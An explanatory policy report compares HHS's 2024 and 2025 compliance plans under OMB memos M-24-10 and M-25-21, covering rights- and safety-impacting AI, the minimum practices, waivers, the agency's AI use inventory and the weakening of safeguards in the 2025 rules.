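# HHS compliance plans for the federal AI-use memos M-24-10 and M-25-21

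## What the plans are and the 2024 rules behind them

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published two compliance plans explaining how it will follow White House rules on the federal government's own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies, sets these rules. HHS published the first plan, *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, in September 2024 under the Biden administration. It published the second, *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, on 30 September 2025, after the Trump administration had replaced the rules.

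HHS works through large components that it calls Divisions (the 2024 plan uses "OpDiv" and "StaffDiv"). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the biggest public health insurance programmes, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles public health, and the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) funds family assistance and child welfare. The Chief AI Officer (CAIO) is responsible for the use of AI across all Divisions. OMB also told each large agency to set up an AI governance board, a group of senior officials that meets at least twice a year, chaired by the Deputy Secretary with the CAIO as vice-chair.

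OMB issued the first set of rules on 28 March 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) from that day gives examples of how HHS was already using AI. CDC used it to predict the spread of disease, and CMS used it to find anomalies in drug costs. The administration wanted a person to verify AI results behind critical diagnoses in federal health care. It also wanted people harmed by AI used in fraud detection to have a remedy.

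### The duty to publish a plan

The *AI in Government Act of 2020* requires these plans. Section 104 directs OMB to send every agency head a memo on the use of AI. Within 180 days of the memo or an update to it, each agency head must send OMB a plan "to achieve consistency with the memorandum" and post it on the agency's website. An agency is exempt only if it states in writing that it does not use AI and does not expect to.

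Congress gave OMB 270 days to write the memo, a deadline that passed in September 2021. Two and a half years later, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually cited as M-24-10. The Act also calls for an update within two years and then every two years for another ten, which runs to 2036 if counted from March 2024. OMB therefore told agencies to publish a plan within 180 days and every two years until 2036.

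OMB kept the same cycle in the replacement memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo is dated 3 April 2025, and HHS published its second plan on the last day of the 180-day window.

OMB published a draft of M-24-10 in November 2023, received 208 written submissions, and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters wanted each compliance plan to name the officer responsible for each promise. OMB deliberately left out this requirement, saying that staff change and a fixed list would confuse people. Others wanted the plans kept secret from potential attackers, which OMB could not allow because the Act requires publication.

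The rules bind agencies, but OMB wrote in M-24-10 that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public, which leaves enforcement to OMB and the agencies. One commenter doubted that OMB could lawfully order agencies to stop using non-compliant AI. In response, OMB cited the 2020 Act, the Advancing American AI Act, and its long-standing power over federal information technology. It would not commit to withholding money from agencies that did not comply.

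### Which AI the rules cover

M-24-10 applies to AI that an agency develops, uses or buys, and to AI that others develop or use on its behalf. Its definition of AI includes any system that learns from data, however simple, but excludes software that only follows human-written rules.

M-24-10 governs HHS's use of AI, but not its regulation of AI. The memo does not apply when FDA reviews a company's AI-based medical device, but it would cover an AI tool that FDA staff used to help sort the applications. Even a product that is exempt while an agency checks whether its maker has broken the law is covered if the agency uses it to examine a different target.

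The 2024 memo also excludes basic and applied research, unless it is meant to build a particular application for the agency. This exclusion probably covers much of NIH's work. The memo excludes test methods and standards meant for general use too, along with AI that is part of a national security system. OMB kept all these exclusions in the 2025 memo.

HHS also pays for programmes that states run. States decide who is eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and state and local agencies investigate child abuse. Commenters asked OMB to extend the safeguards to these programmes as a condition of federal funding. OMB declined because the memo concerns agencies' own use of AI, though it encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when they set criteria for grants. A state's AI system for deciding Medicaid claims could therefore affect many people without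 coming under M-24-10. HHS (2024) issued separate recommendations that April for state and local governments on AI in public benefits.

### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

M-24-10 requires no special safeguards for most of the AI an agency uses. Its stricter requirements apply to two categories of use, and a use can belong to both.

Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, where the decision has a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on one of the following:

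- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, insurance or employment;
- access to critical government resources or services, including health care, or the ability to apply for them.

AI is safety-impacting if its output directly triggers an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being (including mental health), the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. The action or decision does not have to concern an identified individual, so AI that guides an outbreak response could qualify.

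Both definitions require the AI's output to be a "principal basis" for a decision. OMB never defined the phrase or set a threshold, so an agency has to judge in each case whether the decision rests mainly on the output or whether the output is one input among several. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected on the day of release. In *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), EPIC asked for the categories to cover more than systems that serve as a principal basis. Other commenters had complained to OMB that the draft definitions were too broad and would cover harmless uses.

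To reduce the guesswork, OMB attached two lists of purposes, fourteen for each category, for which AI is presumed to qualify. An agency must treat a use on the lists as rights-impacting or safety-impacting unless its CAIO documents otherwise. The entries that matter most to HHS are these:

- Health care, which appears in identical words on both lists. It covers the medical functions of devices, diagnosis, the choice of treatment, health-risk and suicide-risk assessments, flagging patients for intervention, and "allocating care in the context of public insurance".
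- Benefits, on the rights list. This covers decisions on access to, eligibility for, or revocation of critical government services, as well as fraud detection and penalties.
- Child protection, also on the rights list, with adoption matching, custody recommendations, and judgements on whether a parent is fit to keep a child.

Because health care is on both lists, a diagnostic tool at an HHS clinic starts out in both categories. Some commenters wanted OMB to list every use of AI in health care, but OMB preferred entries specific enough for an agency to act on the risk. It rejected a closed list because uses change quickly and risk depends on context. It also rejected risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. A use on neither list can still meet a definition, so the agency has to check.

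The lists are worded more loosely than the definitions. A use is on a list if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, and AI can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. Such a use is in the category unless the CAIO removes it, so much of M-24-10's practical effect depends on how often CAIOs remove uses.

### The fifteen minimum practices

OMB set nine minimum practices for AI in either category. An agency must complete the first three before it uses the AI and follow the other six for as long as the AI is in use.

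1. Complete an impact assessment. The agency records the purpose and expected benefit of the AI, with metrics where possible, then the risks, the people most affected and the ways the system could fail. It also documents where the data came from and whether they suit the task. If a vendor will not hand over its data, the agency must get a sufficient description of them. The agency should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks.
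2. Test the AI in a real-world context. Conditions should match those of actual use as closely as possible. An agency without access to a vendor's model can send it queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.
3. Get an independent evaluation. Someone with no direct part in developing the system reviews the assessment and the test results. The agency must build this review into an existing process, such as the Authority to Operate (ATO), the security approval that a federal IT system needs before use.
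4. Monitor the AI. Staff watch for declining performance, for changes in its effect on rights and safety, and for attacks specific to AI.
5. Re-evaluate the risks regularly. People must review the system at least once a year and after any significant modification, and must repeat the real-world testing each time. An internal authority outside the development and operating teams takes part.
6. Mitigate new risks. The agency can change the AI or add manual checks. If the risk stays unacceptable, it must stop using the AI as soon as practicable.
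7. Train the operators. They need to know how to interpret the output and how to resist automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence.
8. Provide extra human oversight. The agency identifies the decisions that the AI may not make without further human involvement. Where nobody could step in fast enough, the system needs a fail-safe.
9. Give public notice in plain language. The AI's entry in the use case inventory, the agency's yearly public list of its AI uses, serves as the general notice. People who deal with a service that relies on the AI, and whom it is likely to affect, must also get reasonable and timely notice.

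Rights-impacting AI carries six more. The first two come before use and the rest continue during it.

10. Assess fairness and mitigate discrimination. The agency documents any data on protected characteristics such as race or age, checks whether other data could act as a proxy for them, and tests whether the AI performs worse for some groups. If it cannot adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the AI for decisions.
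11. Consult affected communities and the public. Usability tests, hearings and calls for comment all qualify. For a fraud-detection tool the agency can consult a representative group in place of its suspects. Bad feedback does not oblige the agency to drop the AI, unless the agency itself concludes that the AI would do more harm than good.
12. Monitor for discrimination after launch. Where mitigation falls short, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function.
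13. Notify people who receive an adverse decision. If use of the AI results in a denial of benefits, the applicant must learn of it, with a way to contact the agency and information on any right of appeal.
14. Maintain human consideration and remedy. A person who contests the outcome should get a timely hearing from a human being. Existing appeal systems can serve.
15. Offer an opt-out. People should be able to choose a human alternative easily. This does not apply where the agency uses the AI function solely against fraud or cyberattacks, or in a criminal investigation.

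The last two are the weakest of the fifteen because each applies only "where practicable". The first three are the hardest to meet for an agency that has bought a finished product, because the vendor holds much of the information the agency must document. Some commenters suggested adding the checks to FedRAMP, the government programme that reviews the security of cloud services so that many agencies can rely on the result. OMB replied that a text-summarising tool needs very different testing for summarising news articles than for reviewing veterans' benefit applications.

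### The deadline and the three ways out

Agencies had to apply the practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI until they complied. OMB first proposed 1 August but gave agencies four more months after many commenters called that date too aggressive. Agencies do not need to apply the practices while they are only evaluating a product for possible purchase, or while they are running controlled tests to meet the requirements.

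Otherwise, a presumed or actual rights-impacting or safety-impacting use could escape some or all of the practices in three ways, which are easy to confuse. OMB adds to the confusion in the appendix to M-24-10 by referring to CAIOs waiving the presumption, when it means making a determination.

| | Determination | Waiver | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The CAIO, who may not delegate it | The CAIO, who may not delegate it | OMB, at the agency's request |
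| Ground | The presumed use does not actually meet the definition | A practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations | The use cannot feasibly comply by 1 December 2024 |
| Effect | No minimum practice applies | One or more practices fall away and the rest still apply | The agency gets more time for all the practices |
| Duration | Open-ended, with yearly certification | Open-ended, with yearly certification | Up to one year, with no renewal |

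For each determination or waiver, the CAIO must have a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context, report the decision to OMB within 30 days, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. A single decision can cover a group of closely related systems if their risks are substantially identical. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and waiver with its justification, as far as the law allows, or announce publicly that it has none.

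For the opt-out practice alone, a CAIO can also grant a waiver if the human alternative would be less fair or if an opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency.

Several commenters thought this gave the CAIO too much discretion and proposed time limits on waivers or no waivers at all. OMB responded with the yearly certification and the public summaries. EPIC still wanted stricter oversight of both waivers and determinations. The worry seems reasonable, because the official who must promote AI within the agency also decides when the safeguards don't apply, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision first. A determination is more powerful than a waiver because it removes all the practices at once.

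Agencies needed OMB's agreement for an extension. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110*, issued in August 2024, set 15 October 2024 as the deadline for requests. Each request had to explain why the use could not comply, how the agency would limit the risk in the meantime, and how it would reach full compliance. The guidance also made the inventory the main public record of the system. Agencies had to submit it by 16 December 2024 and label each use rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. For rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, they also had to answer questions on many of the practices and disclose whether they had requested an extension.

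### An example: scoring benefit applications

Suppose an HHS Division decides applications for a benefit itself and buys a model trained on past decisions. The model scores each application for likely eligibility. Caseworkers glance at the low-scoring files and reject nearly all of them.

The model learns from data, so it is AI. Benefit eligibility is on the list of rights-impacting uses, and the model also meets the definition of rights-impacting AI because its score is the main basis for a decision about one person's access to a service, even if a caseworker signs the rejection. All fifteen practices apply, even though nobody's safety is at stake, because the first nine cover both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI and the other six cover rights-impacting AI.

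Before launch, the Division would have to write the impact assessment, test the model on realistic applications and have someone outside the project review the results. It would also have to check whether the scores are less accurate for groups such as older applicants, and consult people who apply for the benefit. Once the model is running, the Division must keep monitoring it, review it every year and train caseworkers to question the score. It must also tell rejected applicants that AI played a part in the decision and how to appeal to a person. Where practicable, applicants should be able to opt out of being scored.

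The Division might have fewer obligations if the facts were slightly different. If the score only set the order in which caseworkers read the files, and they read every file in full, the CAIO could determine that the score was not a principal basis for the decision, and no minimum practice would apply. If the Division lacked the staff to offer a route without the score, the CAIO might waive the opt-out for undue hardship and leave the other fourteen practices in place. If the vendor had been unable to supply accuracy figures for different groups until the spring of 2025, HHS could have asked OMB for an extension by the October deadline. If the Division used the score solely to detect fraud, it would not have to offer applicants an opt-out, but it would still have to notify those it turned down and, where practicable, give them a human hearing.

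## HHS's first plan, September 2024

The first plan is seven pages long, counting the cover and the table of contents. The CAIO's office at HHS wrote it and took its headings from M-24-10: governance, innovation, and risk. The office named no AI systems in it. Most of the text describes work the office had only begun or meant to do later, often with the qualifier "as necessary" or "as applicable".

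*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that all 24 of the largest federal agencies had published a plan by October 2024, 19 of them on time. This was a big improvement on the response to a 2019 executive order on AI, under which only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans they owed.

In a review for EPIC, *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) examined 31 plans, including HHS's, and found most of them abstract and disconnected from the AI the agencies were actually using. Its examples come from other agencies, but the criticism also fits HHS's plan. The one good sign in the review was that many agencies had adopted the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but HHS's plan did not mention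 it.

### Who was in charge

OMB gave agencies until 27 May 2024 to designate a CAIO and convene a governance board. Around that date HHS replaced its CAIO, Greg Singleton, with Micky Tripathi, who was already the national coordinator for health information technology. FedScoop's *HHS names acting chief AI officer* reported that Tripathi would serve while HHS looked for a permanent officer.

In a July reorganization, HHS moved AI policy from the Assistant Secretary for Administration to Tripathi's office, which took on a second name, the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP) (ExecutiveGov, 2024). Inside ASTP, a new Chief Technology Officer was to oversee the CAIO's office and the offices for data and digital services. Tripathi therefore headed both ASTP and, as acting CAIO, an office two levels below.

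Washington Technology's *Inside the HHS reorganization to prioritize AI and emerging tech* (2024) reported that Tripathi held three jobs that October: assistant secretary, national coordinator and acting CAIO. Of the CAIOs whom agencies had publicly named, 89% also held another significant post, and Wang and colleagues asked whether such officials could give AI governance enough priority. The question matters more when a CAIO has to rule on determinations and waivers, which nobody else may sign. HHS's deadline for those decisions, 1 December 2024, fell while its acting CAIO had two other jobs. Meghan Dierks took over as permanent CAIO in January 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios*. In March 2026 HHS undid the reorganization and returned its department-wide technology roles to the Chief Information Officer.

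The governance board first met in May 2024 and planned to meet again in late fall, which would satisfy OMB's minimum meeting frequency. The Deputy Secretary chaired the board, the acting CAIO co-chaired it, and senior leaders from the Divisions were members. HHS did not describe the board's discussions or indicate that the board would review individual AI uses. The plan leaves decisions on waivers to the CAIO's office.

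### What HHS had done and what it promised

The plan mixes finished steps with intentions, sometimes in the same paragraph. Separated, they look like this:

| Subject | Done or under way by September 2024 | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | An order that each Division name a Senior Liaison for AI, as the single contact for the CAIO's office; internal memos on what M-24-10 required | A community of practice where staff could share knowledge about AI |
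| Department-wide policy | A review of the Divisions' existing AI policies | New or replacement policies "as necessary" |
| Classifying uses | First talks with Divisions about which uses might be rights-impacting or safety-impacting | Criteria for deciding |
| Waivers | Nothing reported | A written procedure during fiscal 2025 |
| Minimum practices | Nothing reported beyond the duty itself | A written procedure during fiscal 2025 |
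| Inventory | Senior Liaisons enlisted to help compile the 2024 list | A standard taxonomy of the data to collect, with a focus on signs that a use affects rights or safety |
| Barriers to using AI | A list of five | A strategy for removing them during fiscal 2025 |
| Staff and code | A search for a permanent CAIO | A lead official for AI recruitment; public release of custom-built code, including models |

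HHS had made fair progress on governance. It had an officer, a board and a system of named contacts, though it reported only that it had required Divisions to choose these liaisons, so some may not yet have done so. Most of the work on risk was still to come. HHS had promised a written waiver procedure in fiscal 2025, which ran from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. It could keep that promise and still not have the procedure until ten months after the deadline for which Divisions might need it. The procedure for the minimum practices was almost certain to be late, because HHS wanted it to reflect the first year's experience of helping Divisions comply. OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, about halfway through the fiscal year.

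The five barriers were funding and procurement, IT infrastructure, data management, cybersecurity, and a shortage of people with AI skills. The list is typical. Two thirds of the plans that Wang and colleagues examined identified barriers, most often money, staff and infrastructure. Yet about two thirds of agencies had not specifically requested AI funding in their 2025 budget papers. Those that had, excluding the Department of Defense, requested an average of $270,000 for the CAIO's office.

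### How a Division was to comply

HHS wanted the CAIO's office and the Divisions to review current AI uses before 1 December 2024 and to continue these reviews afterwards. One such use would be a purchased tool that flags patients for follow-up, a purpose on both of OMB's lists.

1. The Division identifies the tool as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. The Senior Liaison is the contact for the CAIO's office, which applies the criteria it is still drawing up.
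2. The two offices compare what the Division has already done with the minimum practices. The Division might have monitored the tool for years and never had an outsider evaluate it.
3. The CAIO's office helps to close the gaps. Where the missing evidence is in the vendor's hands, HHS may ask the vendor to update its documentation or run tests voluntarily.
4. If a gap remains, the CAIO's office considers a waiver for the particular practice, alongside a plan for compliance. In October 2024 only, the office could also help the Division prepare a request to OMB for an extension.
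5. If none of this works, the Division stops using the tool until it complies.

The third step looks the weakest. A vendor with a signed contract may have little reason to do unpaid testing or to reveal how its model performs, and HHS mentioned no way to compel cooperation. But Tobin-Miyaji notes that a separate OMB memo, M-24-18, required agencies to bring contracts for such AI into line with M-24-10 by the same date or end them. HHS did not explain how it would use the threat of termination, and a Division that depended on a product would find it hard to end the contract.

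HHS promised a written procedure for issuing, denying, revoking and certifying waivers. It promised only criteria for deciding whether a use belonged in either category in the first place, with no procedure for recording why the CAIO had removed a presumed use. This left a gap in the documentation of determinations, which are more powerful than waivers.

### Using the reviews HHS already had

HHS wanted to use existing processes where possible rather than build a separate approval system for AI. The CAIO's office planned to work with the officials responsible for IT and information security, and to rely on the ATO and the Enterprise Product Life Cycle (EPLC) where it could. The EPLC is the department's standard method for managing an IT project from first proposal to retirement, with reviews along the way.

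HHS gave the idea one sentence and did not specify which practice it would check at which point, but EPLC reviews and the ATO may suit different practices. EPLC reviewers could ask for the impact assessment early in a project, before the Division had spent much money, and for test results later. The ATO, which OMB had suggested for the independent evaluation, comes just before launch, when an official can still refuse authorization.

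An ATO is also a security decision, and it can cover a whole platform. ACF had two tools in development, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information* and *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*. For both, HHS reported that an ATO was in place and named the system as Horizon, ACF's version of the commercial data platform Palantir Foundry. At the same time, it reported that the privacy assessment was still under way and the data documentation was only partly complete. Unless HHS added new questions to the ATO, a Division could hold one without having done much of what M-24-10 required.

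### The 2024 inventory

HHS published its inventory on 16 December 2024, the day it was due. It had 271 entries, up from 163 the year before. HHS sorted them by stage: 59 initiated, 57 in acquisition or development, 35 in implementation and assessment, 104 in operation and maintenance, and 16 retired.

HHS reported more AI use cases for 2024 than any other agency. According to Government Executive's *HHS’ 2024 AI use case inventory shows move toward internal chatbots*, more than two dozen entries were for chatbots, up from seven in 2023. An internal assistant called ChatCDC accounts for seven entries, so the total counts uses and is higher than the number of systems. HHS's plan three months earlier had not mentioned generative AI, although 25 of the 42 agencies whose plans Wang and colleagues studied reported that they were developing internal guidance on it.

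HHS labelled four of the 271 uses, or 1.5%. Two were rights-impacting, at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which supports care in underserved areas, and two were safety-impacting, at ACF. For the whole government, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives 351 labelled uses out of 2,133, about 16%, as of 23 January 2025. The five largest inventories differ enormously:

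| Department | Uses | Labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1.5% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Interior | 180 | 0 | 0% |

The government-wide share of 16% makes HHS look more exceptional than it was, because Justice and Veterans Affairs supplied more than three quarters of the labels. Without those two departments, the share falls to about 5%. Several other departments, including State and Transportation, labelled nothing.

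Still, HHS was low even compared with 5%, and its work in health makes that harder to explain than it would be at Interior. Veterans Affairs is the natural comparison because it also works in health, although it treats patients in its own hospitals, while HHS mostly pays for care, regulates it and funds research. Research doesn't explain the gap either, because OMB told agencies to leave most research and development out of the inventory, so much of the AI at NIH should not be among the 271. The exceptions were research uses that already influenced decisions about individuals and those with an approved agreement to move into agency operations.

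### What happened on 1 December 2024

None of the four labelled uses was running when the deadline passed. FedScoop's *HHS reports 66% increase in AI uses as agencies release inventories* (2024) noted that the two HRSA uses were at the "initiated" stage and the two ACF uses were in acquisition or development. HHS gave January 2025, the month after it published the inventory, as the starting date for both HRSA projects.

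If HHS's own labels were right, the deadline did not require it to switch off any AI. None of the 139 entries in implementation or operation carried a label, so the fifteen minimum practices did not apply to any of them. The practices required before use would apply to the four tools when they approached launch.

OMB wanted each agency to list its determinations and waiver summaries on its AI website by 1 December. Such a list from HHS could settle the matter. HHS's inventory page, which it last reviewed in January 2026, links to the yearly inventories but not to a list of this kind. HHS may have posted one elsewhere or taken it down. The web entries for the labelled uses, such as *Scholarship Insight* and *Site Application Analysis*, don't settle the matter either, because they have no fields for OMB's questions on extensions and the minimum practices.

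Extensions were very common elsewhere. The federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) counted 227 labelled uses across government on 16 December 2024, 206 of them with an extension. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, mitigation of new risks and impact assessments. Many had done part of the work, but an agency needed an extension if even one practice was missing. The council's *AI in Action* (2024) reported finished impact assessments for more than 80% of labelled uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

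The council did not break down the 206 extensions by agency. HHS had little reason to request any, because OMB considered how taking the AI offline would affect a government service, and HHS's four tools were not yet providing one. Twenty-one labelled uses had no extension, so HHS's four could all be among them.

A lack of waivers would also be unsurprising, since a CAIO need not excuse a tool that nobody is using. The absence of determinations is harder to interpret. If any of the other 267 entries served a purpose on OMB's lists, such as diagnosis or fraud detection, the CAIO should have signed a determination and HHS should have published it. It would be surprising if a health department had no such uses, but without a published list of determinations, an outsider cannot tell whether HHS made some and did not post them or never tested its uses against the presumptions.

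## The 2025 rules and HHS's second plan

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* quotes the order's policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance* (2025), explains that the order directed OMB to bring M-24-10 into line with this policy. OMB rescinded M-24-10 and issued M-25-21 in its place on 3 April 2025. It also replaced M-24-18, the memo on AI contracts, with M-25-22.

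In the White House announcement of the new memos, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies were falling behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the memos would remove unnecessary restrictions and make agencies more efficient.

The announcement gave no figures, and the agencies' own accounts support the argument only in part. HHS's 2024 list of barriers included procurement but not OMB's safeguards. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed about 20 of the plans that agencies wrote under M-25-21. Months after OMB had withdrawn M-24-10, agencies still mostly complained about data, infrastructure, skills and money. The Department of Energy did complain about bureaucracy, because its staff could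 not use the latest AI tools until the services had FedRAMP authorization, but FedRAMP is a security review that predates both memos. However, an agency may be reluctant to tell OMB in a public plan that OMB's rules are the problem.

### One category and seven practices

M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI, which covers uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. OMB's definition includes effects on civil rights and privacy, access to programmes such as insurance and employment, critical government services, human health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets. OMB removed the environment from the list, along with the reference to AI that only has the potential to affect safety.

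M-25-21 reduced the fifteen minimum practices to seven: testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback. Part of the reduction comes from merging, since monitoring now covers four of the old practices. The table shows the substantive changes.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In a real-world context | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes; the agency also plans how to reduce risks |
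| Impact assessment | No use of the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | No such test; adds a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Independent evaluation | A separate practice, built into an approval process | A reviewer's comments within the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review "where feasible" |
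| Operator training | Required, including on automation bias | Required, with no mention of automation bias |
| Human oversight | The agency identifies decisions the AI may not make without further human involvement | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI only, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Public involvement | The agency consults affected communities | End users and the public have an option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
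| Tests for disparities across groups | Rights-impacting AI | None |
| Notice to people using a service that relies on AI | All AI in either category | None |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Rights-impacting AI | None |
| Opt-out | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | None, except in pilots |

The new independent review is much weaker than the old evaluation. Under M-24-10, the reviewer had to make sure that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, the reviewer points out "potential concerns or gaps", and the official who accepts the risk must see these comments but can go ahead anyway. OMB wants agencies to place this official at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose someone accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. Such a person will know the work well but also have a strong interest in launching the system.

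The 2025 rules keep some protection against discrimination. The impact assessment must describe any data on protected characteristics and the measures planned against harms such as unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor for effects that may break civil rights law. But they no longer have to measure whether a model is less accurate for some groups, or check whether other data act as a proxy for race or age. An agency that skips these checks can easily miss the discrimination it is supposed to mitigate.

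The loss of notice also weakens the right of appeal. Someone denied a benefit can still ask for a human review, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to disclose that AI played a part, so the applicant may contest the refusal without knowing about the AI score.

Outside observers have tended to stress the continuity. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that the new memo had kept a significant number of the earlier risk practices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes M-25-21 as similar in its elements but more flexible and agency-driven. Both descriptions are fair for the checks an agency runs on its own system, but they fit less well for the protections for the people affected, where most of the cuts fell. AI that affects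 only safety is a small exception, because M-24-10 did not require appeals or public consultation for it, while M-25-21 requires appeals and feedback for all high-impact AI.

### Who decides what counts as high-impact

The most important change is probably in the sentence that introduces OMB's list of presumed uses. In 2024, a use was on the list if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. In 2025, OMB presumes that a listed use is high-impact only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for the decision. Because this is also the main test in the definition of high-impact AI, an agency has to answer the hardest question before the presumption applies.

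Under the old presumption, if a Division thought that a diagnostic aid was only one input among several, the CAIO had to document why and publish a summary. Under the new wording, the Division can conclude that no presumption arose, so there is nothing to document or publish. A cautious agency could read M-25-21 as still requiring a record, because elsewhere in the memo OMB treats the list as a set of categories and requires written documentation whenever a use within them falls outside the definition. OMB also warns that AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. It did not settle which reading is right.

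Determinations are also easier to make. Only the CAIO could make one under M-24-10, but M-25-21 lets "an appropriate agency official" do so, with written notice to the CAIO. OMB did not define "appropriate", so the official could be the manager who wants to use the AI. M-25-21 also drops the specific risk assessment and the yearly certification. The CAIO must still track determinations and can reverse one at any time, and the agency must still publish a summary of each. The memo is less clear about when CAIOs must report determinations to OMB. The text has CAIOs provide them on request, while the table of deadlines at the end calls for yearly reports.

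This delegation is practical for a department as large as HHS, where a single official with other duties would otherwise have to rule on every presumed use. But the CAIO now checks decisions only after they are made, and only by choice.

Pilots are a new exemption. The exemptions that OMB allowed in 2024, for product evaluations and controlled tests, did not extend to most real-world use. Under M-25-21 a pilot can involve real patients or applicants without having to meet the minimum practices, on four conditions:

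- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The CAIO has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

OMB set no maximum size or length, so the strength of the first condition depends on the CAIO.

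Under the combined changes, the benefit-scoring model described earlier is high-impact if caseworkers reject nearly everyone with a low score. The Division must then test and assess the model and offer appeals, but it no longer has to check the scores for bias against older applicants, tell rejected applicants about the AI or let them opt out. If the score only sets the order in which caseworkers read the files, the Division could decide that the model does not trigger the presumption, and the CAIO might never hear of it. If the Division first runs the model as a certified pilot in one region, even the remaining practices apply only where practicable.

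### Waivers, deadlines and the list of uses

The rules on waivers barely changed. OMB kept the same wording for both grounds, which are greater overall risk and an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The CAIO must still grant each waiver personally, and the duties to report, certify and publish it remain. OMB removed the opt-out and the special waiver for it.

OMB gave every agency a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices or safely stop using the AI, and this time it did not offer extensions. M-24-10 had ceased to apply on the day OMB issued its replacement, so agencies were not bound by the old safeguards during the year they had to meet the new ones. Agencies with a full one-year extension under the old memo, which would have had to comply by December 2025, gained four months and had fewer practices to meet.

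M-25-21 replaced the two lists of presumed uses, which had 28 entries in total, with one list of 15. The new list still includes health care, in shorter form, covering medical devices, diagnosis, patient risk assessment, treatment, and the allocation of care under public insurance. OMB no longer mentions suicide risk, addiction risk or flagging patients for intervention, though "risk assessment" may include them. The list also still includes decisions on federal benefits and the detection of benefit fraud.

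The 2025 list omits child protection and protective actions for older and disabled people, which shared an entry in 2024. OMB gave no reason in the memo for the removal. AI that recommends taking a child from a parent would still be high-impact under the general definition, because such a decision has a legal effect on people's rights. But staff would have to recognize this themselves, and if they concluded otherwise, they would not have to give anyone a written determination. Since states make many of these decisions and neither memo binds them, the change matters mainly for the child welfare work that ACF does itself.

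### What HHS promised in September 2025

HHS's second plan follows the order of M-25-21. It begins with innovation, which the first plan had placed after governance, then covers governance and ends with risk, under the heading "Fostering Public Trust in Federal Use of AI". The five barriers of 2024 became seven "opportunities", with new ones for product development and for operations and maintenance. HHS also planned to consolidate its IT policies and drop "burdensome and unmandated directives".

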